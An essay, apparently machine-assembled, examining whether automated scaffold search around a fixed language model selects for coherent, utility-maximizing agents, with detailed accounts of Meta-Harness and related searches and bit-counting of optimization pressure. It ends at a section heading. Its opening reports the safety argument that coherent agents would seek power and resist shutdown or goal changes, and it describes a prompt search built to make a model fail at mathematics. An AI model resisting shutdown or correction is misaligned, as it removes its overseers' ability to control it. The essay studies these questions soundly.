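# How strongly scaffold optimization selects for coherent agents

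## Scaffolds, coherence and the argument that links them

Scaffold optimization automatically improves the software around a language model while leaving the model itself unchanged. This software, called the scaffold or, by many researchers, the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that enable a text generator to carry out tasks. The language model is called the base model, and together with its scaffold it forms a composite agent. Engineers used to write scaffolds by hand, and many still do, but developers now also run scaffold searches. In a scaffold search, a language model proposes new scaffolds, a program scores each candidate on a set of tasks, and later proposals build on the results.

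In decision theory, the study of how agents choose, an agent is coherent when a single scale of value, called a utility function, can represent all its preferences. Since the late 2000s, people who work on AI safety have debated whether capable AI systems will tend to become coherent. The argument that they will is that an incoherent agent wastes things it values. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that authors usually infer from this that coherent agents would probably look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. The same argument can be applied to scaffold search. If incoherent agents waste things, they should score worse, so a search that keeps the best scorers should drift towards coherent agents, even if nobody changes the model's weights or tries to make the agents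 coherent.

### What a scaffold edit changes

An agent might be asked to repair a function that misreads dates. Its base model can only take in text and produce more text. The scaffold adds a shell for running commands, a memory file for notes, a checker that runs the project's tests, and a short control program that connects these to the model.

The control program joins the instructions, the bug report and the contents of the memory file into one text and sends it to the model. The model's output contains a command, perhaps one that prints the faulty function. The control program runs the command in the shell, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the work is done. The run then ends, even if the model never called the checker.

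Now someone edits one rule of the control program so that the checker runs automatically when the model outputs that it is done. If a test fails, the failure message goes back to the model and the run continues. The model's weights haven't changed, so it still assigns the same probabilities to continuations of the same text. But it now receives different texts, and saying it is done is no longer enough to end the run, so the composite agent submits fewer broken repairs.

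*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The edit above replaces Σ and leaves θ alone. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into six parts, including an interface that turns the model's output into executable actions and a layer that checks and repairs results. Scaffold edits can have large effects. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark from changing the scaffold around a fixed model. The paper's own automated search gained less because it started from good scaffolds, beating the best earlier design by 7.7 points of accuracy on a text classification test.

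### What training changes

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside it. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token, computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The gradient is the list of those computed effects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like those in the high-scoring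 attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. Engineers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained, but the base model inside a scaffold has usually gone through reinforcement learning as well.

Reinforcement learning and scaffold optimization both use scores to guide changes, and both can raise the same benchmark result, but they change different things. Reinforcement learning improves the model's choices among a fixed set of actions, given a fixed way of observing the world. A scaffold edit can add or remove an action or hide an observation, which, as Ren and colleagues point out, changes the decision problem the model faces. Scaffold edits are also discrete steps, made by search or rewriting rather than gradient descent. A developer can read and undo them, which is hardly possible with a few billion small changes to weights.

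Some systems change both the scaffold and the model's weights. *SIA* (2026) combines scaffold edits with weight updates, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a single model both to edit its scaffold and to solve the tasks. If an agent of this kind became more coherent, it would be hard to tell whether the scaffold edits or the weight updates were responsible. The argument about scaffold search concerns the simpler case in which the model's parameters stay fixed, as in *AutoDesign* (2026), a system for long design tasks.

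### Preferences, utility and coherence

A preference is a ranking of two options. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an option has uncertain results, its expected utility is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Suppose a bus always takes 40 minutes to reach work, while a train takes 25 minutes four days in five and 90 minutes on the fifth. A commuter who minds every minute equally can value each journey at minus its length in minutes. The bus then has an expected utility of −40 and the train has 0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × (−90) = −38, so she takes the train. Her colleague, who has an impatient boss, might value the 90-minute journey at −120. For him the train's expected utility is −44, so he takes the bus. Both maximize expected utility, but with different utility functions.

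Some preferences don't fit such a function. Suppose a tenant comparing three flats prefers the second to the first because it is cheaper, the third to the second because it is larger, and the first to the third because it is nearer to her work. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the first flat's number would have to be higher than the third's, the third's higher than the second's, and the second's higher than the first's. If she starts in the first flat and pays £500 in moving costs each time she moves to one she prefers, three moves bring her back to it £1,500 poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. She is following a dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some available alternative and does worse in at least one case. Here the alternative is to stay in the first flat and keep the £1,500.

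Cycles are only one kind of incoherence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that maximizing expected utility represents an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z. The tenant violates this one.
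- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still does so after someone mixes both with the same chance of a third thing.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain, and none is so good that the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary loss.

Coherence means satisfying all four conditions. The theorem contains no claim about waste or dominated strategies, as *There are no coherence theorems* stresses, so a separate argument is needed to show that incoherence leads to loss.

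Any agent maximizes some utility function in a trivial sense, because after the fact anyone can write down a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. The same is true of a falling stone. In a review under johnswentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, the user DragonGod similarly argues that viewing a calculator as an agent does not help anyone predict its behaviour. An agent is a utility maximizer in the useful sense if one fairly simple utility function predicts its choices across many situations, including situations that were not used to find the function.

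### The argument in four premises

*There are no coherence theorems* reconstructs the general coherence argument roughly as follows: an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximized expected utility, sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies, and therefore they will be coherent. This reconstruction doesn't explain why advanced agents would avoid dominated strategies, and selection is one possible explanation. In *Some existing selection theorems*, johnswentworth writes that selection should produce an approximately coherent strategy if the space of strategies is rich enough, the process can find the dominating ones, and the theorem's assumptions fit the process. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of a researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others, which is more or less what scaffold search automates.

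For scaffold search the argument needs four premises:

1. Scaffold search selects whole agents by task score.
2. The selection is strong enough to separate small differences in performance.
3. Incoherent behaviour costs score on the tasks used.
4. An agent that avoids those costs is a utility maximizer in a sense that predicts what it does elsewhere.

If the first three are true, a search will tend to keep agents that avoid the disadvantages of incoherence. The fourth extends this to the agents' behaviour outside the search. Any one of the four can be false while the other three are true.

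Premise 1 is close to a plain description of what the search loops do. Lee and colleagues define the goal as finding the scaffold

H\* = argmax_H E[ r(τ, x) ],

where x is a task, τ is the record of one run on it by the fixed model inside scaffold H, r is the reward for that run, and E is the average over tasks and runs. The reward attaches to the whole run, so the score belongs to the composite agent and to neither part alone. Every candidate contains the same model, though, so the search can choose only among agents that differ in their scaffolds. Nor is score always the only criterion. When the amount of text the model must read also matters, Lee and colleagues keep the candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts. A developer who picked the final scaffold mainly because it was cheap to run would break premise 1, however much incoherence costs in points.

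A search can reliably detect small differences between agents only if it tests them on enough tasks. An agent that solves 60 percent of tasks on average will, by chance, score between about 55 and 65 percent on roughly two-thirds of random samples of 100 tasks. If an inconsistent habit makes it fail one more task in a hundred, the effect is too small to distinguish from that variation. Scoring also can't remove the habit if every candidate has it. Sometimes a search selects none of its new candidates. *HERO* (2026), which ran the method of Lee and colleagues for comparison, kept the initial scaffold whenever no candidate beat it. Premise 2 could therefore fail even on tasks where incoherence hurts performance, if the effect is small and the search uses few tasks.

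Whether premise 3 holds depends on the tasks. *Understanding Selection Theorems* describes a cleaning robot that prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, and then prefers a bare one. It applies and removes polish endlessly, so anyone who scores robots by finished rooms will discard it. A coding agent could fail in the same way by repeatedly rewriting a function and restoring the old version until its steps run out. But much inconsistency would not lower a coding agent's score. The agent might favour speed over readability in one project and readability over speed in the next, and the checker would pass both repairs. The scaffolds of Lee and colleagues reset their state between tasks, so a choice in one task cannot undo the work of another. Theory does not guarantee that inconsistency hurts performance either. *Let's look for coherence theorems* offers a proof that, in general,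 an agent cannot always do strictly better by becoming a utility maximizer.

Even if a large and careful search gets rid of the agent that undoes its own work, the winning scaffold may simply contain a rule against restoring an earlier version of a file more than once. That rule prevents the loss on every coding task without giving the agent a consistent ranking of anything. When booking flights, the same agent could still cycle among three itineraries, as the tenant did among flats. Or the agent may pursue passing tests with perfect consistency because its prompt sets that goal, and pursue something else just as consistently under another prompt. A utility function that fits its coding would then fail to predict its other behavior. Premise 4 would be more plausible if searches tended to find general remedies before narrow ones. Lee and colleagues offer a little support for this, since they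 think coding models tend to write reusable procedures rather than brittle, hard-coded solutions. But these procedures manage what the model reads, and an agent could reuse them across many tasks without having consistent preferences over outcomes.

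## How scaffold search works and how many candidates it tries

Premise 1 is that scaffold search selects whole agents by task score. How far this is true depends on where the candidates come from. A search can work like breeding, where variation produces the candidates and their scores determine which of them have descendants. It can also work like repair, where an engineer studies a failure, fixes the cause and uses the score to check the fix. Meta-Harness, the search system of Lee and colleagues, does some of both, and one of their experiments partly separates the two.

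### One round of Meta-Harness

The search starts from a few scaffolds that people wrote. A program runs the base model inside each scaffold on the search set, the tasks whose results guide the search. It saves the scaffold's source code, scores and execution traces in a folder. A trace is the full record of a run, with every prompt, tool call and model output.

The proposer, the agent that writes new scaffolds, is Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions specify where to put new scaffolds, which files it may not touch and what to optimize, but not how to diagnose problems. Scoring one scaffold can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than the proposer can read at once, so it searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools and opens the files that look useful. In a ten-round search on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 long tasks in a computer terminal,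 it opened a median of 82 files per round. About 41 percent of the files it opened were source code, 40 percent were traces and only 6 percent were score summaries.

The proposer then writes one or more new scaffolds, each a single Python program. A quick test catches programs that don't run. The system runs the rest on the whole search set and saves their code, scores and traces in new folders for the next round. The proposer never receives results from the final test.

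Evolutionary methods usually have a rule for choosing parents, the earlier candidates that the next ones modify. AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms, holds tournaments among scored programs and applies fixed kinds of mutation to the winners. Lee and colleagues estimate that it gives its proposer at most about 22,000 tokens of feedback per step. Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing parents. Its proposer can start from any earlier scaffold, combine several or ignore them all, and low-scoring scaffolds stay in the folders with the high-scoring ones. The proposer often starts from a strong scaffold, though the loop doesn't require it. In the mathematics search, it merged two successful lines of candidates, one better at geometry and the other at combinatorics, into the scaffold that eventually won.

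A bad score therefore doesn't remove a candidate from the search. The program filters candidates by score only at the end, when it returns the Pareto frontier, the candidates that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and input length. For text classification, the frontier held eight scaffolds. The one that added the least to the model's input added about 5,400 characters and classified 40.1 percent of the test examples correctly. The most accurate added about 45,500 characters and reached 48.6 percent. Lee and colleagues chose the most accurate one.

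### Six failures and a winner

The TerminalBench-2 search log shows how the proposer used losing candidates. The search began from two public scaffolds, the better of which, Terminus-KIRA, scored 64.4 percent in the search.

In the first round, the proposer fixed a bug that leaked stray terminal markers into the model's input and rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to clean up after itself. This candidate scored 58.9 percent. The second candidate kept the new prompt, changed how the agent confirms that it has finished, and scored 57.8 percent. In the third round, the proposer noted that both failed candidates used the new prompt, and suggested that the cleanup instructions had led the agent to delete things it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes and got 63.3 percent. The next three candidates also scored below the starting scaffold. The seventh, which was the best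 of the run, left the existing scaffold unchanged and added a command that runs before the model's first turn. The command lists the working directory, the installed programming languages, the package managers and the available memory, and the scaffold puts this list into the prompt.

The proposer drew on six losing candidates that a search keeping only the winners would have discarded. Lee and colleagues describe this as causal reasoning, which seems fair for the step from the second round to the third. The diagnosis that the cleanup prompt did the damage is less certain, because the remaining gap of 1.1 points could easily be chance and nobody tested that prompt on its own.

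One failed candidate is relevant to the coherence argument because it removed a loop in which agents wasted effort. When an agent declared a task finished, Terminus-KIRA showed it a checklist and asked it to confirm. If the agent then ran a command to check its work, the scaffold discarded the declaration, and the agent had to repeat the process. Some runs spent 30 to 60 steps in this loop after effectively solving the task. The loop resembles that of the robot that polishes and strips the same floor, although it was caused by a bug and not a cyclic preference. In the fourth round the proposer deleted the two lines responsible, but the candidate still scored below the baseline. The winning scaffold inherited the checklist and improved the agent by giving it information.

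### What the searches achieved

Lee and colleagues say a typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and finishes within a few hours. For text classification, they tried 40 candidates, two in each of 20 rounds, and the selected scaffold beat earlier designs by 7.7 points. It also led on nine datasets not used in the search, averaging 73.1 percent against 70.2 percent for the best hand-made design.

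The mathematics search took 40 rounds and produced 109 candidates. Each candidate was a program that chose solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000 to show the model alongside a new problem. On 200 unseen olympiad-level problems, the winning program raised accuracy over no retrieval by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Ordinary keyword retrieval came within 1.3 points of the winning program, so most of that gain was available without scaffold search.

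On TerminalBench-2, the best scaffold solved 76.4 percent of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7 percent for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. That is a lead of between one and two tasks out of 89. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for the best competing agent. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so these figures don't show how well the scaffold would do on new tasks. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the scaffold's code for text copied from particular tasks.

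### Reading failures and picking winners

To find out what information the proposer needs, Lee and colleagues repeated the text classification search while withholding some of the records. They also ran best-of-N sampling, in which the proposer writes many scaffolds independently from the same starting point and the highest-scoring one is kept. The figures are percent accuracy on the search set.

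| What the proposer could use | Median candidate | Best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting scaffold only (best-of-N) | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| Earlier code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Earlier code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Earlier code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Best-of-N relies most purely on selection. Its best candidate beat its median by 10.2 points, but part of that lead is luck because the winner was chosen by its score on the same tasks. Showing the proposer the code of earlier scaffolds and which ones had scored well raised the median by 0.6 points but produced a worse best candidate. Summaries of the runs didn't help either. When the proposer saw raw traces, the median candidate scored 50.0 percent, higher than the best candidate under any other condition.

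The winner of the full search scored 56.7 percent, 22.7 points above a typical independent proposal (34.0). Better typical candidates account for 16.0 of those points, and choosing the best candidate over a typical one accounts for the other 6.7. This division is rough because the typical candidate improved partly by building on high scorers, which is also a kind of selection. But the proposer could also build on high scorers in the scores-only condition, where it gained almost nothing. OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, two rival methods with explicit rules for reusing good candidates, peaked at 43.3 and 45.6 percent, about level with independent sampling. GEPA, which optimizes prompts, peaked at 40.2.

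The table gives one figure per condition, with no spread across repeated searches, and covers only one kind of task. A three-point gap between two conditions may be due to chance. The gap of 12 or more points between the raw-trace condition and the rest is less likely to be, and at least the full search gives stable results. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) ran the full search three times with 60 candidates each and got an average test accuracy of 48.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

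It matters a good deal for the coherence argument whether improvements come from selection by score or from the proposer's repairs. Selection by score can in principle preserve any advantage, including one that nobody has noticed or could explain. A proposer that reads traces repairs what looks broken in them. If an inconsistency makes an agent repeat itself in a loop, the loop is visible in the trace, and the proposer may fix it in one attempt without any selection among candidates. But no single run looks wrong when an inconsistency lowers performance by a fraction of a percent across many tasks, so only selection by score could catch it, and selection is the weaker part of the process.

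*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) applied one search procedure to code repair in eight programming languages with three base models. It attributes the gains to fixing recoverable defects in execution, and reports almost no gain for Python or for the model GPT-5-mini, where such defects were uncommon. Each setting had only one run, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any one result.

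### How many candidates other searches score

Other systems try fewer candidates than Meta-Harness and use the scores differently. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one scaffold ten times in a row. In each round, the system runs the current scaffold at least twice on each of the 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks, and a second agent condenses the traces into reports. A third agent edits the scaffold and records which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. The system checks those predictions against the next round's results and undoes the edits that failed. The share of tasks solved rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. The third agent reliably predicted which tasks an edit would fix, but was poor at predicting which it would break.

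*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a stricter search method, Life-Harness, in eight environments including airline bookings, online shopping and databases. In each of six rounds, Life-Harness compares one new scaffold with the current one on the same fresh batch of up to 50 tasks. The new scaffold replaces the current one only if its accuracy is higher. Across four of the environments, the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 27.9 to 59.5 percent. Much of this gain came from a part of the scaffold that watches for repeated actions and stalled progress, then prompts the agent to recover. On simulated household tasks, removing that part alone cut accuracy by 86.5 percent in relative terms. Repeating actions without progress can evidently lower accuracy a lot, and here a monitor outside the model stopped it, which requires no change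 in what the agent prefers.

Miyai and colleagues asked how many tasks it takes to score each candidate. Task-CoEvolve is a version of Meta-Harness that scores every candidate on a changing sample of tasks, weighted towards those on which earlier candidates' results differed. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for proposers that gives each one up to 20 rounds to improve the same bare scaffold.

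| Search | Rounds | New scaffolds | Tasks per scaffold | Which scaffold comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, text classification | 20 | 40 | 50–100 examples | Most accurate on the search set |
| Lee and colleagues, mathematics | 40 | 109 | 250 problems (88 in the paper's appendix) | Most accurate on the search set |
| Lin, Liu and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 89, at least two runs each | Best round, with failed edits undone along the way |
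| Xu and colleagues | 6 per environment | 6 | Up to 50 | Last one to beat its predecessor |
| Miyai and colleagues, text classification | 20 | 60 | 130 examples, or 26 when sampling | Highest estimated score |
| Miyai and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10 | 10 | 89, or 18 when sampling | Highest estimated score |
| Huang and colleagues | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 160 | The last revision |

These numbers are small. Picking the best of 109 equally likely candidates is equivalent to halving the field a little under seven times. Searches try so few candidates partly because scoring them takes time and money. Miyai and colleagues needed 890 task runs, 22 hours and $117 in model fees to score ten candidates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Many of those runs also did little to show which candidate was better. By the end of their sampled search with the same model, every candidate had failed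 the same 21 of the 89 tasks and almost every candidate had solved another 43, which left 25 tasks to tell the candidates apart.

The table's candidate counts understate how much searching developers do, because they leave out the choice among trial searches. Lee and colleagues advise running a few searches of three to five rounds to debug the proposer's instructions, and a late round of their TerminalBench-2 search drew on lessons from an earlier run. In their experience, improving the instructions did more for the quality of a search than adding rounds or candidates. More rounds can still help, though, as when Huang and colleagues doubled the budget from 10 rounds to 20 for two proposers and both ended with better scaffolds. But an extra round gives the proposer more traces to read as well as adding another candidate, so this result isn't evidence that selection matters more than diagnosis.

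### Which models write useful edits

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that better models write much better scaffolds, which is surprising if diagnosis accounts for most of the improvement. It tested seven models as proposers for the same three task-solving models on three benchmarks, covering software repair, tool use and a varied set of tasks that call for written procedures. The best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and no proposer came first on all three. Qwen3.5-9B, by far the smallest, produced the largest gain on the varied tasks, 3.8 points against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, these two models wrote procedures with the same sequence of steps, and either procedure raised the task-solving agent's score from 0.67 to 1.0.

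Evo-Bench suggests the opposite. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model, Huang and colleagues found that gains on 448 held-out tasks ranged from 6.2 points with Gemma-4-31B as the proposer to 16.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each proposer only once, so differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, but the 10.4-point range is much wider than 3.1.

Proposers had different jobs in the two experiments. Lin, Wu and colleagues fixed the tools and the control program, and allowed changes only to written procedures and, on one benchmark, to prompts and memories as well. They also scored each task before using its results to improve the scaffold, so their averages include early tasks that had little or no help. In Evo-Bench, a proposer could rewrite all the code, and the starting scaffold had only a shell and a way to submit an answer. Proposers that built good web search tools gained up to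 34.8 points on search tasks, while Gemma gained 12.5. On office tasks, where missing tools were less of a problem, results ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3, a spread close to the one Lin, Wu and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues had also selected tasks that were sensitive to the scaffold, which would widen any differences. Strong models are probably better at building missing tools, while small models can write a useful page of advice about as well as large ones.

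The model that receives the advice affects the score more than the proposer does. On the tool-use benchmark, changing the proposer moved the final score of any one task-solving model by at most 5.1 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B started 36 points apart. Some models barely used what the search wrote for them. Qwen3-32B opened at least one of the procedures in only 25 percent of its runs, and in those runs it followed the guidance 14 percent of the time. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 were 96 and 76 percent. The search can therefore keep a written rule against an inconsistent habit even though the agent still has the habit. Code edits are more reliable, because a program can block an action whether or not the model follows the guidance.

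### Does the score select the agent?

Premise 1 holds for the searches in the table only with qualifications. The score always comes from whole runs of a composite agent. Life-Harness also uses it to choose which agent survives each round, so the premise fits that system best. In Meta-Harness and Task-CoEvolve, the score is binding only for the final choice. *Agentic Harness Engineering* keeps the best round but removes individual edits, leaving the rest of the scaffold in place. Evo-Bench runs the final test on the last revision even if an earlier one scored higher, and Huang and colleagues found that several proposers reached good scaffolds early and then made them worse.

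A scaffold that wins the search may also be less of an improvement than it appears. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that scaffold search did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than simpler methods with the same budget. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports cases in which the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

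The premise is accurate enough for the coherence argument, but it overstates how much of the improvement comes from selecting candidates by score. In the one experiment that separates this selection from a language model's use of failure records, most of the improvement came from the model reading those records. This doesn't necessarily weaken the argument, since a capable proposer could remove a wasteful inconsistency faster than selection among candidates would. But the proposer would first have to recognize the inconsistency in the traces, which contain only what the agent did on the search tasks.

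## Optimization pressure measured in bits: scaffold search and gradient training

Premise 2 of the coherence argument requires scaffold search to select strongly enough to distinguish small differences in performance. This strength is usually called optimization pressure, which can mean how narrowly a process chooses among candidates, how much information it gets from scores, or how far it changes the agent's behaviour. These three quantities can differ enormously within one process. Gradient training seems to apply far more pressure than a search that tries 60 scaffolds, but the comparison may depend on which quantity is measured.

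### Selection, feedback and change in behaviour

The idea of counting selection in bits comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He proposes ranking all possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them, finding the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved, and taking the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. A fraction of 1 in 1,024 therefore gives 10 bits, and 1 in a million gives 19.9.

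These figures depend on a baseline. *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong reply, objects that the definition doesn't specify what a million random tries would consist of. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several such measures, assumes a default distribution over what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. For scaffold search, a convenient default is what the proposer would produce without selection. Relative to that baseline, choosing one of n equally likely candidates takes log₂ n bits of selection.

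Selection is different from effort. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, "effort" or "pressure" means something like the number of rounds multiplied by the resources each one uses, and "power" means the improbability of the result. A developer who runs two scaffolds on 89 tasks, ten times each, to choose between them has put in a lot of effort for one bit of selection.

Bits of feedback measure how much information the optimizer could get from the scores. A pass-or-fail result provides one bit if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, less if one was more likely, and none if every candidate fails the task.

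The usual measure of change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new agent is than the old one to do each thing, and averages these logarithms over what the new agent actually does. Suppose a coding agent used to run its tests before submitting in 5 percent of runs, and a new scaffold makes it do so every time. Testing is now 20 times as frequent, so the divergence is at least log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, per run. If the search chose this scaffold over a single alternative, it performed one bit of selection.

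Small edits can change behaviour much more than this. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran a prompt search in reverse to find instructions that would make a model fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The search found an instruction that mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into an ordinary request for an answer in a set format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from the format example instead of an answer.

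### Counting a search of sixty candidates

If a proposer writes 60 scaffolds independently and the search keeps the best one, the search applies at most log₂ 60, or 5.9, bits of selection. This is because the winner is at most 60 times as likely to have any given property as a single proposal is. For example, if one proposal in 6,000 has a property, the winner can have it only if at least one of the 60 candidates does, and the chance of that is at most 60 in 6,000, or 1 percent.

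That is the most that selection could do for a single property. The average shift is smaller. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study the case in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score. They prove that the KL divergence between the returned responses and the model's ordinary ones is at most

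ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula uses natural logarithms, so its result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 60 candidates, the bound is 3.1 nats, or 4.5 bits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way.

Earlier papers had treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show with a two-outcome example that it can be far too high. If a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 scores higher, choosing the best of many samples makes the output almost certainly 1. The divergence is at most one bit however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact only when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice. Similarly, if a proposer keeps generating the same idea, a search has fewer distinct candidates to choose from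 than the total number generated.

The search could instead use its 60 candidates in 20 rounds of three, keeping the best from each round and building the next round on it. Each round can make a given edit at most three times as likely as it would be if the search kept one of the three at random. Over 20 rounds, these factors multiply to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which is 31.7 bits. A single round would need 3.5 billion candidates to allow that much selection. The limit on the average shift also rises, to about 12.5 bits, if each round's proposals depend only on the scaffold kept from the previous round.

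All the properties that affect the score share these bits. Suppose a proposer makes independent choices, such as whether to save notes to a file, and each is equally likely to go either way. Making one choice go the right way every time takes one bit, so 12.5 bits could settle at most 12 such choices, and the single selection among 60 could settle only four. If better tools and clearer prompts affect the score more than consistent preferences do, they will take up most of the bits.

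Real searches don't match either calculation exactly. The proposer in Meta-Harness can build on losing candidates, so its 60 or so candidates probably undergo less selection than the 20-round calculation allows. Life-Harness makes one two-way choice in each of six rounds, so it performs at most six bits of selection per environment. A developer who ran eight complete searches and kept the best result would add three bits.

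The feedback is larger, since 60 candidates run once each on 89 pass-or-fail tasks return 5,340 results, or at most 5,340 bits. The real amount is lower because some tasks are too easy or too hard to distinguish the candidates. In the Terminal-Bench search by Miyai and colleagues, only 25 of the 89 tasks distinguished the candidates, which would leave at most 1,500 bits for 60 candidates. A search that uses the results only to pick the best of 60 discards nearly all of this information.

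A proposer that reads the records can use more information than one that sees only the scores. A Meta-Harness search of 60 scaffolds, at up to 10 million tokens of records each, would produce up to 600 million tokens. Even if the proposer read only a thousandth of them, it would read more than a hundred tokens for every pass-or-fail result. Much of that text is useless for improving the scaffold, and the useful information in the rest is hard to quantify. But the proposer can learn what to fix from an error message that names a missing program, and it can't learn that from a failing score alone.

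### What gradient training receives

In pretraining, every token provides feedback. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman, Thinking Machines, 2025) puts the typical loss at about one bit per token. The total loss over a first pass through the data is an upper limit on the information needed to memorize it. Ten trillion tokens would then provide up to about ten trillion bits.

How much of this the model keeps is less clear. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters, which took up 30 trillion bits, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token, enough to hold everything it was shown. But Thinking Machines cites experiments in which neural networks could store only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept about 0.2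 bits per token.

Reinforcement learning gets much less information from each token. In the policy gradient methods commonly used for language models, the strength and direction of each update depend on the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. An update may change billions of weights, but only the advantage provides new information about what the scorer rewards, because the model wrote the attempt before it was scored. Thinking Machines concludes that each attempt, or episode, provides O(1) bits, an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the attempt. An advantage with B possible values provides at most log₂ B bits.

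*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding count for a group of attempts. The rewards from k attempts at a prompt contain k·H(R) bits, where H(R) is the reward's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability. For pass-or-fail rewards this is at most k bits. A model that succeeds half the time gets one bit per attempt, one that succeeds 1 percent of the time gets about 0.08, and one that never succeeds gets none.

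Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 steps, with 64 problems per step, 16 attempts per problem and 10,000 tokens per attempt. The model makes 1,024,000 attempts, so the pass-or-fail rewards provide at most 1,024,000 bits, or about 480,000 if 10 percent of attempts succeed. The attempts total about 10 billion tokens. Pretraining on that many tokens would provide up to about 10 billion bits, roughly 10,000 times the 1,024,000-bit maximum from the rewards.

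| Process | What gets a score or loss | Feedback, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold search, 60 candidates on 89 tasks | 5,340 task runs | 5,340 bits |
| Thinking Machines' mathematics run | 320,000 attempts | 320,000 bits |
| Illustrative reinforcement learning run | 1,024,000 attempts | 1,024,000 bits |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model | 5.3 million attempts | 5.3 million bits |
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | About 10 trillion bits |

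The illustrative run receives about 190 times as many bits as the scaffold search. In reinforcement learning, each score can also affect the weights, whereas a search that only picks winners reduces all its scores to a few choices. Gradient training therefore applies more pressure than scaffold search if pressure means feedback, although reinforcement learning is much closer to scaffold search than to pretraining.

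### Disputes over the one-bit limit

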